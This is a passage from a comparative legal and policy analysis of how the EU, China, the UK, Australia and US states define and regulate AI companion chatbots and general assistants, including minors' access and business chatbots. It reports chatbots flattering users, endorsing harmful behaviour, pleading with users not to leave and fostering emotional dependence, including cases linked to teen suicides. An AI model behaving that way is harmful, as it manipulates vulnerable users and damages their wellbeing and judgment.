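### Parliament's age limit and the KIDS Act proposal

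Members of the European Parliament were the first to ask for a rule that named AI companions. In October 2025, a committee voted 32 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a minimum age of 16 to use social media and AI companions without parental consent, according to the European Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. The full Parliament adopted a resolution on the subject that November. The resolution created no legal duties, so operators did not have to determine whether their products were AI companions.

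The Commission responded on 17 September 2026 with a proposed regulation, the EU KIDS Act (unrelated to the package of the same name in the US Congress). Under the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, children under 15 could not open accounts on their own on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms. Chatbots would face rules about their design instead of an age limit. Surveys may explain why the Commission didn't stop at apps sold as companions. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in France in which 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI said they confide in it.

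Article 14 of the proposal covers both "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess risks before launch and monitor them afterwards, though micro and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring. Chatbots inside social networks or games could not turn on automatically or be displayed prominently, and minors would have to be able to opt out easily.

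Roeingh finds the boundary between the two categories hard to predict but of little legal importance, since the same duties apply to both. For operators, this is an advantage over a law that covers only companions, because makers of general assistants gain nothing by proving that their product isn't a companion. Disputes can still arise over products that may fit neither category. The shop's support bot is probably one of them, because a bot that discusses only orders is hard to describe as "general".

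The proposal shifts the uncertainty to the word "dependencies". According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors. Roeingh reads the text more narrowly, because it targets design that turns companionship into dependency and leaves companionship itself lawful. He gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed her and invites her to come back. No single message looks harmful, but months of them might be. One such message could violate New York's Article 48, whereas under the KIDS Act a regulator would have to show that the pattern was likely to create dependency. The same pattern may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old quite differently. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly mention model training, which produces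 much of a chatbot's agreeable manner.

The proposal is better drafted on memory than New York's law. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, but a safety exception, which New York's law lacks, would let it consider an earlier mention of suicide.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

The Commission published a second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would rewrite EU law on unfair commercial practices as a single regulation and add rules on matters such as manipulative design, influencers and games. Its general rules would apply to all traders, whether or not their product is a companion. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially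 distort their economic behaviour.

This could matter more than the AI Act for the man who tried to cancel the friend app. Article 10 has no threshold of significant harm, so his €288 would not be too small to count. The proposal's list of vulnerabilities is also wider. Besides age and disability, it includes any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. A recent bereavement fits that description much more easily than it fits the AI Act's "social or economic situation". The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements across the EU.

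The limit lies in the word "economic". A plea that keeps a paying subscriber from leaving clearly concerns economic behaviour. The phrase less clearly covers a lonely teenager who spends four hours a night with a free app, although the company may profit from her attention. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome much of the proposal but question its scope and coherence. They leave open whether it can protect consumers who deal with AI agents.

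Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, still have to negotiate both proposals, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only 12 months after it enters into force. Until then, the text-based friend app must make clear to European users that it is an AI, unless that is obvious, and must not manipulate them into significant harm. Unlike California and New York law, the AI Act does not require it to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

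## Defining by the kind of relationship: China, the UK and other proposals

The EU AI Act treats an app that offers friendship or romance much like one that helps with tax returns, while China and the UK start from the relationship between the user and the chatbot. A relationship test comes closer than other tests to the ordinary idea of a companion chatbot, but drafters have to choose words to describe the relationship. China chose "emotional" and "continuous", with a stricter rule for "intimate" relationships. The British government has written mainly about "sexual" ones.

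### How China narrowed its definition

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*. The draft covered any AI product or service that simulated human personality traits, ways of thinking and styles of communication, and that interacted emotionally with people. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, 贾 and 龙 (2026) observed that the definition rested on "emotional interaction", a term that might need clarifying. For example, a shop's support bot that has a first name and apologises for late parcels arguably uses a human style of communication and interacts emotionally with customers.

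The CAC and four other government bodies issued the final text as Order No. 21 on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, according to the full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) has a full English translation. Article 2 now covers "continuous emotional interaction services", such as emotional care, companionship and support, that simulate the personality, thinking and communication of a natural person. The measures exclude customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education, scientific research and "other services that do not involve continuous emotional interaction".

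Geopolitechs interprets the change as a shift from regulating all human-like AI to regulating services that may foster long-term attachment or replace real relationships. That fits the official concern about users' emotional dependence, which Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes as increasingly prominent.

The measures don't define "continuous", which could mean one conversation that lasts all evening or a habit of coming back for weeks. On either reading, a man who tells a chatbot about his divorce once, for ten minutes, has had an emotional interaction but not a continuous one. New York's 2025 law uses the similar word "sustained" but also lists three behaviours that an investigator can look for in a transcript, whereas China's regulators have to judge the service as a whole.

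The word "other" probably makes the exclusions conditional. It implies that customer service, work assistants and the rest are outside the measures because they don't involve continuous emotional interaction, so a work assistant that also comforts its users every night could be covered. Article 22 supports this reading because it requires a security assessment both when a provider launches a human-like interactive service and when it adds "functions related to" one. A company can therefore bring an excluded office assistant under the measures by adding a companion mode.

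It is harder to say whether the measures cover an assistant when nobody has added emotional features but users start to confide in it. They apply to "the provision" of emotional interaction services, which suggests that the provider must be offering such a service. A regulator could argue that a company is providing one if it knows its assistant comforts thousands of people every night and does nothing.

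In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese social science journal article, 董 and 汪 (2026) argue that the core concepts still need work and propose a general clause with a list. Article 2 already has short lists, but their items are whole services, such as "companionship" and "work assistants". A list of features would help providers more, because many products belong on both of Article 2's lists. 董 and 汪 also call for separate duties for direct and indirect providers, which matters when one company supplies the model and another sells the companion chatbot.

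### What follows from being covered in China

Providers must collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and notify that contact. After two hours of continuous use, it must remind the user of the time. When a user asks to leave, it must stop at once and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there, so a friend app that replied "Please don't go yet" even once would break the rule.

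The provider is the first to judge whether these rules apply, since the security assessment is due at launch. App stores must then verify the assessment for any app that provides such a service, so they must also judge whether a chatbot offers companionship. Regulators at provincial level or above can demand an assessment too.

The measures' own fines are capped at RMB 200,000 (roughly $30,000), even where someone has come to harm. Regulators can also suspend new registrations, or order a provider that refuses to correct its faults to stop the service. For a large app, that is a far greater threat than the fine.

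### Virtual partners and virtual relatives

Article 14 forbids providers from offering minors "virtual intimate relationships such as virtual relatives or virtual companions". Children under 14 may use other human-like interactive services only with a guardian's consent. The draft had no such ban, but it restricted virtual relatives for elderly users. The final text dropped that restriction and encourages companionship for the elderly.

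The scope of the ban depends on how one word is translated. Geopolitechs writes "virtual companions" in its translation of the article and "partners" in its commentary. If the word means any companion, the friend app is illegal for everyone under 18, but if it means a romantic partner, the app may be lawful for a 15-year-old without a parent's consent. The second reading is more plausible because the article gives the word as an example of an intimate relationship, alongside relatives, and because a ban on every companion would leave very little for the consent rule to cover.

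On that reading, a character's label can determine whether a provider may offer it to a minor. A "big sister" who comforts a girl every night is a virtual relative, so the provider can't offer her to a minor. The same character, with the same memory and messages, is probably allowed as a "best friend". The words "such as" mean a regulator could treat a best friend as intimate too, but the article gives no criterion for doing so. Both characters are still subject to the general rules, including a ban on inducing emotional dependence and harming users' real relationships.

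Article 14 concerns the role the service offers, but China's regulators are also working on how such a character looks. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), also from Han Kun, describes a separate CAC draft on digital virtual humans, so an animated friend may eventually fall under two sets of rules.

### The UK's plan for "romantic companion" chatbots

On 15 June 2026, Keir Starmer, then the UK's prime minister, announced a minimum age of 18 for some chatbots, along with a ban on social media for under-16s. The UK government's *Social media to be banned for under 16s in landmark government move* describes these "romantic companion" chatbots as "designed to simulate sexual relationships or roleplay with users". It says "similar intimate functionalities" will be restricted for under-18s on chatbots more widely.

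*Growing up in the online world* (2026), the progress statement that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament that month, words the plan differently. It applies the age limit in one passage to services "whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships to their users" and in another to services that "primarily offer sexualised content". General assistants will have no age limit, but users will have to prove they are over 18 to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

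These phrases don't cover the same products. An app that plays a devoted boyfriend and refuses anything explicit is a romantic companion in ordinary English, but it doesn't primarily offer sexualised content, and it is hard to call the relationship sexual. A role-play site where one conversation in ten turns explicit doesn't have sex as its primary purpose either, so it would face only the restriction on features.

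The statement words that restriction inconsistently. Its foreword refers to features "specifically designed to enable" sexually explicit interaction, but its chapter on chatbots drops "specifically designed". The difference matters when a teenager coaxes a general assistant into writing a sexual story, because the assistant can evidently do this but nobody designed a feature for it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism made this criticism of the plan. *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, also discusses the limits of an outright ban.

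### The government's reasons

Ministers relied on a consultation with more than 116,000 responses. More than 80% of those who answered the full version raised chatbots that expose children to explicit content or draw them into sexual discussions. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child sexual abuse material, told the government that companion chatbots which steer children towards sex can resemble grooming. In *Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*, Kendall, the technology secretary, told Parliament that parents worried most about bots that "mimic intimate relationships and exploit vulnerabilities". She said the UK would be the first country to ban chatbots that offer sexualised content to under-18s. China had issued its ban on virtual partners for minors two months earlier, but that ban depends on the relationship, not on sexual content.

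The government left general assistants open to children because of their benefits. Parents and young people ranked finding information and learning as the top benefits, and DSIT expects using chatbots critically to become an important skill.

DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the fuller response published in July, reports that 80% of respondents to the full consultation saw particular risks where chatbots mimic friendship, as did 68% of those aged 16 to 21 who answered the children's version. The government accepted that such friendships can harm children's social and emotional development, but it didn't extend the age limit to them. Instead, it promised mandatory breaks for all under-18s who use chatbots, with experts to advise on how long and frequent the breaks should be.

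That restricts a feature and avoids having to decide which bonds count. A girl who confides in a general assistant would get the same break as a boy who asks it about fractions.

### Where the UK plan stands

None of this is law yet. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 added section 214A to the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful online content. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains that the section lets a minister make regulations requiring providers to restrict children's access to services or particular features. The power is broad enough to cover both halves of the plan, but it protects only children. DSIT left the detailed definitions to those regulations, which it promised within a year of July 2026.

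The first regulations, which deal with social media accounts, went to Parliament on 8 December under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. *Childhood first* (2026), from the culture department (DCMS), which now leads on the subject, lists what the next set, due by May 2027, will cover: contact with strangers, livestreaming, overnight curfews and attempts to get round the account rules. Chatbots aren't on that list. The government had not dropped the plan in the autumn, since DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, has entries on protecting children from AI chatbots and on how the mandatory breaks will work. Operators can't yet tell which of the competing phrases will become the legal test.

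### McStay's objection

Andrew McStay, who studies technology and society at Bangor University, thinks the government has focused on the wrong kind of relationship. In 2025 he and Vian Bakir surveyed 1,009 British teenagers aged 13 to 18 who used AI companions. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports that 78% of them used ChatGPT. Their most common reason was to get advice, while romance and sex came last at around 5%. Just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once. McStay concludes that a policy built on a special category of companion product will miss most actual use.

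The survey supports that conclusion, but partly because it counts users so broadly. McStay and Bakir screened only 1,279 teenagers to find 1,009 users of AI companions, so about 79% qualified. A figure that high means that "companion" included ordinary use of a general assistant, and "getting advice" may cover a question about revision as well as one about a father's drinking. The finding on confiding is stronger evidence for his point, because it concerns what happened between the teenager and the chatbot. In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues welcome the government's attention to the risks but argue that young people have bigger worries about AI.

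A defender of the plan could answer that how often teenagers use chatbots for romance doesn't show how severe the harm is. Five per cent of the sample is about fifty teenagers, but the same share across the country would be a great many. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found that documented emotional harms generally involved people who had turned to chatbots for romance or mental health support, so romance may be rare and still account for a good share of the worst cases. The finding on mental health support favours McStay, since the UK's age limit wouldn't affect a service used for that purpose. The Virginia report also found such harms among adults, whom the British plan leaves out.

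### What "intimate functionality" would change

McStay sees problems with both narrow and broad definitions. Regulations that cover only sexual role-play miss the assistant that a teenager treats as a confidant. If they cover "companionship" or "emotional support" more broadly, the drafter has to define empathic design in a statute, and a well-funded developer will argue that its product falls just outside the definition.

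McStay's solution is to redefine the government's phrase "intimate functionalities". In the press release, the phrase follows a sentence about sexual relationships and begins with "similar", so the government probably meant sexual features. McStay applies it to "emulated empathy". He distinguishes weak empathy, in which a system detects and responds to someone's emotional state without feeling anything, from strong empathy, which adds feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility. Under his definition, a chatbot has an intimate functionality when it has only weak empathy but its makers designed it to appear to have strong empathy.

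This comes from IEEE 7014.1-2026, a standard that the engineering body published in June 2026. McStay chaired the group that wrote it. Its 29 recommendations include explaining weak empathy to users when they sign up and again during long sessions, and visibly flagging replies that simulate support. It also recommends that providers look for early signs of dependency and steer distressed users towards human help.

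This definition depends on a property of the design, which McStay finds in every general assistant tuned to sound warm, so it no longer matters whether a product is a companion. That closes the gap he complains of, but it makes the choice of duty much more important. If the government used his definition to keep its promise to restrict such functionalities for under-18s, every assistant would need a colder version for children, much as New York's Article 48 requires. A duty to explain and flag would place little burden on operators. The standard doesn't settle the choice, because its recommendations also cover exploitative design, manipulation and age verification for sexual interaction, and a legislator who adopted it would still have to decide which of them to make binding.

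McStay's definition also has the problem of proof that any test of design has, because a model can pick up a caring tone in training without anyone choosing it. A regulator using the definition would do better to ask how the replies read to a user than what the makers intended.

### Rules on content in the UK and Australia

Some companion apps already fall under British law because of the content they produce. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that in January the regulator Ofcom began investigating Novi Ltd, whose character chatbot had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK. Ofcom is examining whether the company broke the rule that sites which allow pornography must check users' ages, a question that doesn't depend on whether its characters show affection.

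Outside pornography, whether the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on its technical functions. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act applies if the chatbot is, or is part of, a service that lets users share content or search more than one website or database. A standalone chatbot that does neither isn't covered. According to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), this is why Ofcom could investigate X over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok but couldn't investigate the separate Grok service in the same way. The DCMS consultation, open until 26 January 2027, covers which AI services should have duties on illegal content. It is separate from the plan for under-18s and won't produce a definition of a companion. Ofcom looked at companions more directly in *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper published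 in November on how people in the UK use them.

Australia's rules mention companions by name but also attach their duties to content. The country's eSafety Commissioner announced them in September 2025, calling chatbots that encourage suicide or hold sexually explicit conversations a "clear and present danger" to children (Bloomberg, *AI Chatbots Are ‘Clear Danger’ to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says*, 2025). According to Digital Watch's *Australia introduces strict online child safety rules covering AI chatbots*, the codes require age checks before access to pornography, self-harm material and similar content, and they cover both AI companions and chatbots. An Australian operator therefore gains little by arguing that its product isn't a companion. However, the codes don't limit how affectionate a chatbot can be towards a child if it never produces such material.

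### What each word for the bond leaves out

| Word or idea | Where it appears | What it misses | What it may cover by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | UK plan | Chaste romance; friends and confidants | Sex education or fiction, if a feature counts as explicit |
| Intimate (relatives, partners) | China, Article 14 | A best friend or mentor with the same hold on a child | A harmless grandmother character in an otherwise covered app |
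| Emotional and continuous | China, Article 2 | A single crisis conversation; reliance without emotional talk | A work assistant with a sympathetic manner and loyal users |
| Emulated empathy | McStay | A plain-spoken bot to which people become attached | Nearly every polite chatbot |

The deaths behind the American laws show why the choice of definition matters. The UK's restriction on explicit features would have applied to the bots that drew Juliana Peralta into sexual conversations, but not to the one she confided in, and it would not have helped Adam Raine. China's wording fits both teenagers' long conversations better, but in Raine's case a court or regulator would first have to decide that a general assistant was providing an emotional interaction service.

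A definition that requires a "continuous" relationship excludes new users, the people a law can most easily help. Someone in crisis on the first night with a new app has no continuing relationship with it. A drafter can avoid this by asking whether the service offers a lasting bond, rather than whether a given user has formed one. Coverage then starts at launch. China's text can be read this way, and its requirement of an assessment at launch makes sense only if it is.

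### The friend app and the support bot

China's measures clearly cover the friend app, because it simulates a personality, offers companionship and keeps up the relationship from one evening to the next. Under the more plausible reading of Article 14, its operator may still offer it to teenagers, as long as the character doesn't become a boyfriend, girlfriend or relative. Since users can steer a conversation towards romance, the operator would have to identify which users are minors and train the character to decline a romantic role with them.

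In the UK, the same app would remain available to a 13-year-old, because its primary purpose is friendship and the age limit wouldn't apply. The operator would have to put any explicit features behind an age check and impose breaks on under-18s, but the character could still tell a child that it had missed her. Among the places considered so far with rules specifically for companions, the UK would be one of the most lenient towards an app whose whole appeal is affection without sex.

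China's measures don't cover the support bot as long as it keeps to orders and returns. The UK plan exempts it more firmly, because DSIT excludes chatbots "typically used in business or customer service settings". "Typically" protects the shop much better than California's "used only for", since one customer who treats the bot as a confidant doesn't change how people typically use it. But the exemption may be too broad, because the maker of a general assistant sold mainly to offices could claim it while teenagers use the assistant at home. McStay's definition is the only one here that would clearly cover the shop's bot. A bot that writes "I'm so sorry, I know how upsetting this is" displays concern it doesn't have, and under the IEEE recommendations the shop would have to mark that sentence as simulated.

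## General assistants and business chatbots

The general assistant among the five sample products is warm and has a memory, but its operator offers it for any task and never advertises it as a friend. Whether it counts as a companion chatbot depends almost entirely on which definition applies.

| Law, bill or plan | Does it cover the general assistant? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 and Adam's Law | Very probably | It is capable of meeting social needs, and people don't use it "only" for business purposes |
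| New York, Article 47 (2025) | Probably not | Whether anyone designed it to simulate a relationship, and whether it asks unprompted emotional questions |
| GUARD Act as introduced (bill) | Yes as a chatbot; arguable as a companion | Whether its maker designed it to encourage "interpersonal or emotional interaction" |
| GUARD Act as amended (bill) | Probably, as a companion | It responds to users' emotional disclosures |
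| New York, Article 48 (2026) | Yes | It gives ongoing, adaptive responses and can discuss any topic |
| EU AI Act | Only through the duty to disclose that it is an AI | The Act has no companion category, and its emotion rules require biometric data |
| EU KIDS Act (proposal) | Yes, if minors can use it | The proposal names "general conversational chatbots" |
| China's interim measures | Probably not, unless the provider adds a companion mode | Whether the provider offers continuous emotional interaction |
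| UK plan | No age limit, but restrictions on some features | Sexual content is not its primary purpose |

### The doubtful verdicts

Under Article 47, New York's 2025 law, the dispute is about emotional questions and the word "designed". The law counts only "unprompted or unsolicited" questions that go beyond a direct response to a user's prompt. If a user tells an assistant to act as her boyfriend and ask her every evening how she feels, she has solicited every one of those questions. The more clearly a user asks for a companion, the weaker the argument that New York's law covers it. In California, her success in creating a companion would be evidence of what the assistant is capable of.

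The operator could also rely on the exclusion for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Whether it applies depends partly on what the company's leaders tell the public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared ChatGPT to the AI in the film *Her* and announced that it can "act like a friend". A New York regulator could quote both remarks against a company that called its assistant a productivity tool. Manatt's law firm commentary, *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, calls the definition broad, so an operator shouldn't assume that its assistant is outside it.

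An operator whose general assistant is found to be a companion would face the heaviest burden under the amended GUARD Act. The bill would require the operator to verify every user's age and turn away everyone under 18, including pupils who only want help with algebra.

### How lawyers read California's definition

California has the broadest companion chatbot definition in force, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers general assistants. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), a law firm commentary published three weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, concludes that the definition "presumably aims to capture most general-purpose LLMs" (large language models) because it depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of its purpose. Another law firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, also advises that purpose is "not the determining factor" unless an exemption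 applies.

Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* describes a "narrower category" of chatbots that are "designed to engage users" in ways that can meet social or emotional needs. On that reading, the operator of a general-purpose assistant has a good defence.

SB 243's text better supports the broad reading, under which general-purpose assistants can be companion chatbots. Its definition of a companion chatbot never uses the word "designed", which Perkins Coie's paraphrase substitutes for "capable". Legislators had narrower definitions available in New York's law and their own AB 1064, and they declined to exclude general-purpose models from SB 243. A year later they reused the definition in Adam's Law, after committee staff had written that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots.

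TechNet itself now reads the definition broadly. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the trade group wrote that the definition "scopes in general-purpose AI systems". The group was arguing for lighter duties, so it had a reason to stress how many products the law covers, but its members will still find it awkward to argue the opposite in court.

Perkins Coie's best argument is that a legislature that uses the term "companion chatbot" and excludes productivity tools presumably did not mean to cover all chatbots. But courts normally apply a statutory definition even when it is wider than the term's ordinary meaning. The firm also concedes that the distinction between companion and functional chatbots may not always be clear, and advises companies whose tools personalise conversations to check whether the law covers them.

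ZwillGen's working test is slightly too broad. It covers any system that can hold a conversation of several turns and that a user can prompt to show human-like qualities. Because the test leaves out social needs, it would cover a coding assistant that makes a joke but declines to talk about anything except code. It also treats several turns in one conversation as if they were "multiple interactions". Neither point is a reason to exclude the sample assistant, which will talk about anything and remembers what users told it last month.

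### Why no court has settled it

No court appears to have ruled on the definition as of early December 2026. SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, after the deaths that prompted the best-known lawsuits. A private plaintiff must also show an injury that resulted from a violation, so a missing protocol alone isn't enough to bring the question before a judge. Prosecutors can't seek the heavier penalties in Adam's Law for violations of most of its duties until July 2027.

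Lawyers for bereaved families have mostly argued questions that courts can decide without ruling on whether the chatbot was a companion. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes disputes over whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech, whether it caused a suicide, and whether the First Amendment protects its output. In *Garcia*, the case over Sewell Setzer's death, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage.

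The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 didn't need a definition of companion chatbots either. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they filed separately in their own courts under consumer protection laws, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate human compassion. Three of the eight, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, have new chatbot laws that don't take effect until 2027. The states also accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). A state attorney general can therefore sue over a chatbot's conversations even if the chatbot falls outside every companion definition.

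OpenAI has little reason to ask a court whether the definition covers it, because it accepts the law's duties. It supported Adam's Law and said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027, and the office must publish the data. These reports may provide the first useful evidence of how operators classify themselves. If the makers of the main assistants file, they will have treated their products as companion chatbots, though a cautious company might file without conceding that the definition covers its product.

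### How many people confide in an assistant

Surveys show that many teenagers use general assistants for personal matters, but the numbers depend heavily on what the survey counts. In McStay's British survey, most of the teenagers used ChatGPT and just over half had confided something serious to an AI. In the United States, a February 2025 report from Minnesota's attorney general found that roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% of them at least weekly and 11% daily. The gap between "ever" and "daily" matters for a law about dependence, because the half includes teenagers who tried a companion app once, and they aren't the users legislators worry about.

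Romance is even harder to measure. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, told legislators that 20% of students have had a romantic relationship with an AI. McStay found that only around 5% of his sample gave romance or sex as a reason for using companions. Both figures may be accurate, since the first counts students who have ever had such a relationship and the second counts reasons for use, but a drafter would get a very different idea of the problem depending on which one they used.

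The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites the best-known estimate for adults, drawn from OpenAI's own data, that 560,000 of the company's weekly users may show signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The estimate measures distress among users, and doesn't show that they treat the product as a friend or that it made them ill. Clinical reports are more limited. One psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has treated 15 patients with delusions after long chatbot use, but experts don't claim that chatbots cause psychosis.

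The same analysis describes an experiment by Stanford computer scientists, published in *Science* in March 2026, which found that AI-generated answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour by the user 49% more often than answers from people recruited online. Participants who had a single conversation with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also trusted such systems more and wanted to use them again. These shifts in attitude are small and far from a teenager's dependence on a chatbot, but they happened in one sitting, so a definition that requires a sustained relationship would miss them.

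A small share of an assistant's conversations can still involve a great many people. Suppose an assistant has 500 million weekly users, who each hold ten conversations a week, and that people seek company in only 0.5% of those conversations:

- The assistant holds 5 billion conversations a week, so 25 million of them are for company.
- If each person who seeks company does so five times a week, those 25 million conversations belong to 5 million people.
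- Those 5 million people are 1% of the assistant's users, but five times the entire audience of a friend app with a million users.

Rare use is also hard for outsiders to find. If an assistant had 800 million weekly users, OpenAI's 560,000 would be 0.07% of them. An investigator who read the conversations of 1,000 random users would have a roughly even chance of finding none of the 560,000. A test based on a product's main purpose, like the one in the UK plan, also misses the 5 million, because 99% of users are doing something else.

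Operators hold the logs that could replace these assumptions with counts. The California reports will include the number of times each operator referred a user to a crisis service. This measure is narrow, but outsiders can't get it now.

### For and against covering assistants

The argument for covering assistants starts with the cases of harm linked to them. The committee's staff listed eight cases in which families, investigators or the press have linked a chatbot to suicide or violence by a teenager or young adult. Six involve ChatGPT and two Character.AI. One of the six is a 17-year-old in Georgia who had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. Another is a 23-year-old in Texas whose last conversation lasted four hours and ended with ChatGPT telling him "i love you".

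ChatGPT accounts for six of the eight cases, but it also has a far larger audience, so the count doesn't show that an assistant is more dangerous per user. Some of the six also have little to do with companionship. The man suspected of a shooting at Florida State University had asked about firearms and about when the student union was busiest, and any definition based on friendship would fail to cover that conversation. The three deaths by suicide are stronger evidence, because the chatbot was allegedly a confidant in those cases and a law limited to apps sold as companions would have applied to none of them.

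Users can also move from companion services to general assistants. Character.AI announced in October 2025, after several lawsuits, that it would bar under-18s. A 15-year-old who lost a companion there could immediately ask a general assistant to play the same character. If the law covers only companion services, it may do little more than move these conversations to general assistants.

However, most people who use an assistant want a letter drafted or an equation explained, and every duty affects them too. In its letter, TechNet asks legislators to consider a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for schoolwork. Adam's Law limits her to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting, which could cut her off while she is revising for an exam. New York's Business Council said Article 48 would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government.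 That overstates the law's effect, since an operator can keep minors by removing the twelve features. But removing those features from a general model takes work, and some operators may prefer to shut teenagers out. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told California's legislators that risk assessments and audits are disproportionately expensive for small companies.

These objections are stronger against some duties than others. A protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts doesn't affect the algebra pupil, because she never triggers it, and it applies to the conversations that went wrong in the three deaths. There is a good case for requiring every general assistant to have one. A daily time limit affects every user, and the evidence that it would protect a teenager who confides in the assistant without harming one who studies with it is much weaker.

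### When a business chatbot drifts

A shop's support bot can become a confidant without anyone at the shop deciding it should. Suppose the shop replaces its scripted bot with a licensed general model and instructs it to help with orders and be friendly. A widower asking about a kettle mentions that the house has been quiet since his wife died. The bot says it is sorry and asks how he is coping. He tells it, and comes back the next evening with no order to discuss. By the end of the week, the bot has remembered personal details, asked about his feelings and kept up a conversation about his life.

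| Chatbot | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 | New York, Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's bot that will discuss anything | Probably covered, since customers no longer use it "only" for customer service | Arguable, because it shows the three behaviours but nobody designed it to simulate a relationship | Covered, because it can respond on other topics |
| Tutor for all school subjects | Covered if it can also act as a friend; there is no exclusion for education | Probably outside, unless it regularly asks pupils how they feel | Covered |
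| Workplace assistant for staff | Excluded while staff use it only for work | Outside | Exempt, whatever topics it can discuss |

The widower's conversations leave the shop in a weaker position under Article 47 than it had with its old bot. The shop can no longer claim with confidence that it uses the bot solely for customer service, so its defence depends on the word "designed". It could argue that it asked for a friendly manner and did not intend the bot to become a friend. That defence weakens once staff have read the transcripts and left the bot unchanged.

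Confining the bot to orders and returns solves the problem in all three columns, but it creates another if a customer is in danger. If a customer writes that he wants to die and the bot gives him the number of a suicide hotline, it has arguably responded on another topic, and the shop could lose its exemption under Article 48. A court would be unlikely to remove the exemption for that, but the text contains no exception, and a cautious lawyer might advise the shop to have the bot repeat that it can help only with orders. A drafter could prevent this with a clause stating that a referral to emergency or crisis services doesn't affect an exclusion.

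The tutor's position in California depends on what it will talk about. If it answers every personal remark by returning to the lesson, it probably meets no one's social needs. If it runs on a general model, is patient and has few limits, a lonely pupil can make it a friend as easily as she could a general assistant. The text of Adam's Law in GovBuddy turns off long-term memory for children by default, but its definition of memory excludes information needed for a user's preferences, "including, but not limited to, educational settings". A tutor could therefore keep a pupil's year group and syllabus. It is less clear whether it could also remember that she struggles with fractions, since it learned that from earlier conversations.

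Workplace assistants get the most lenient treatment. Article 47 protects only people who use an AI companion "for personal use", so an accountant who uses the firm's assistant to check a spreadsheet isn't a "user". Article 48's exemption depends on the purpose for which the business makes the system available, so an assistant remains exempt even if it can discuss burnout and an employee tells it about hers. SB 243's exclusion is stricter because it depends on what the bot is "used only for". If she talks to the assistant about her burnout every week, the employer may need the protocol for suicidal thoughts.

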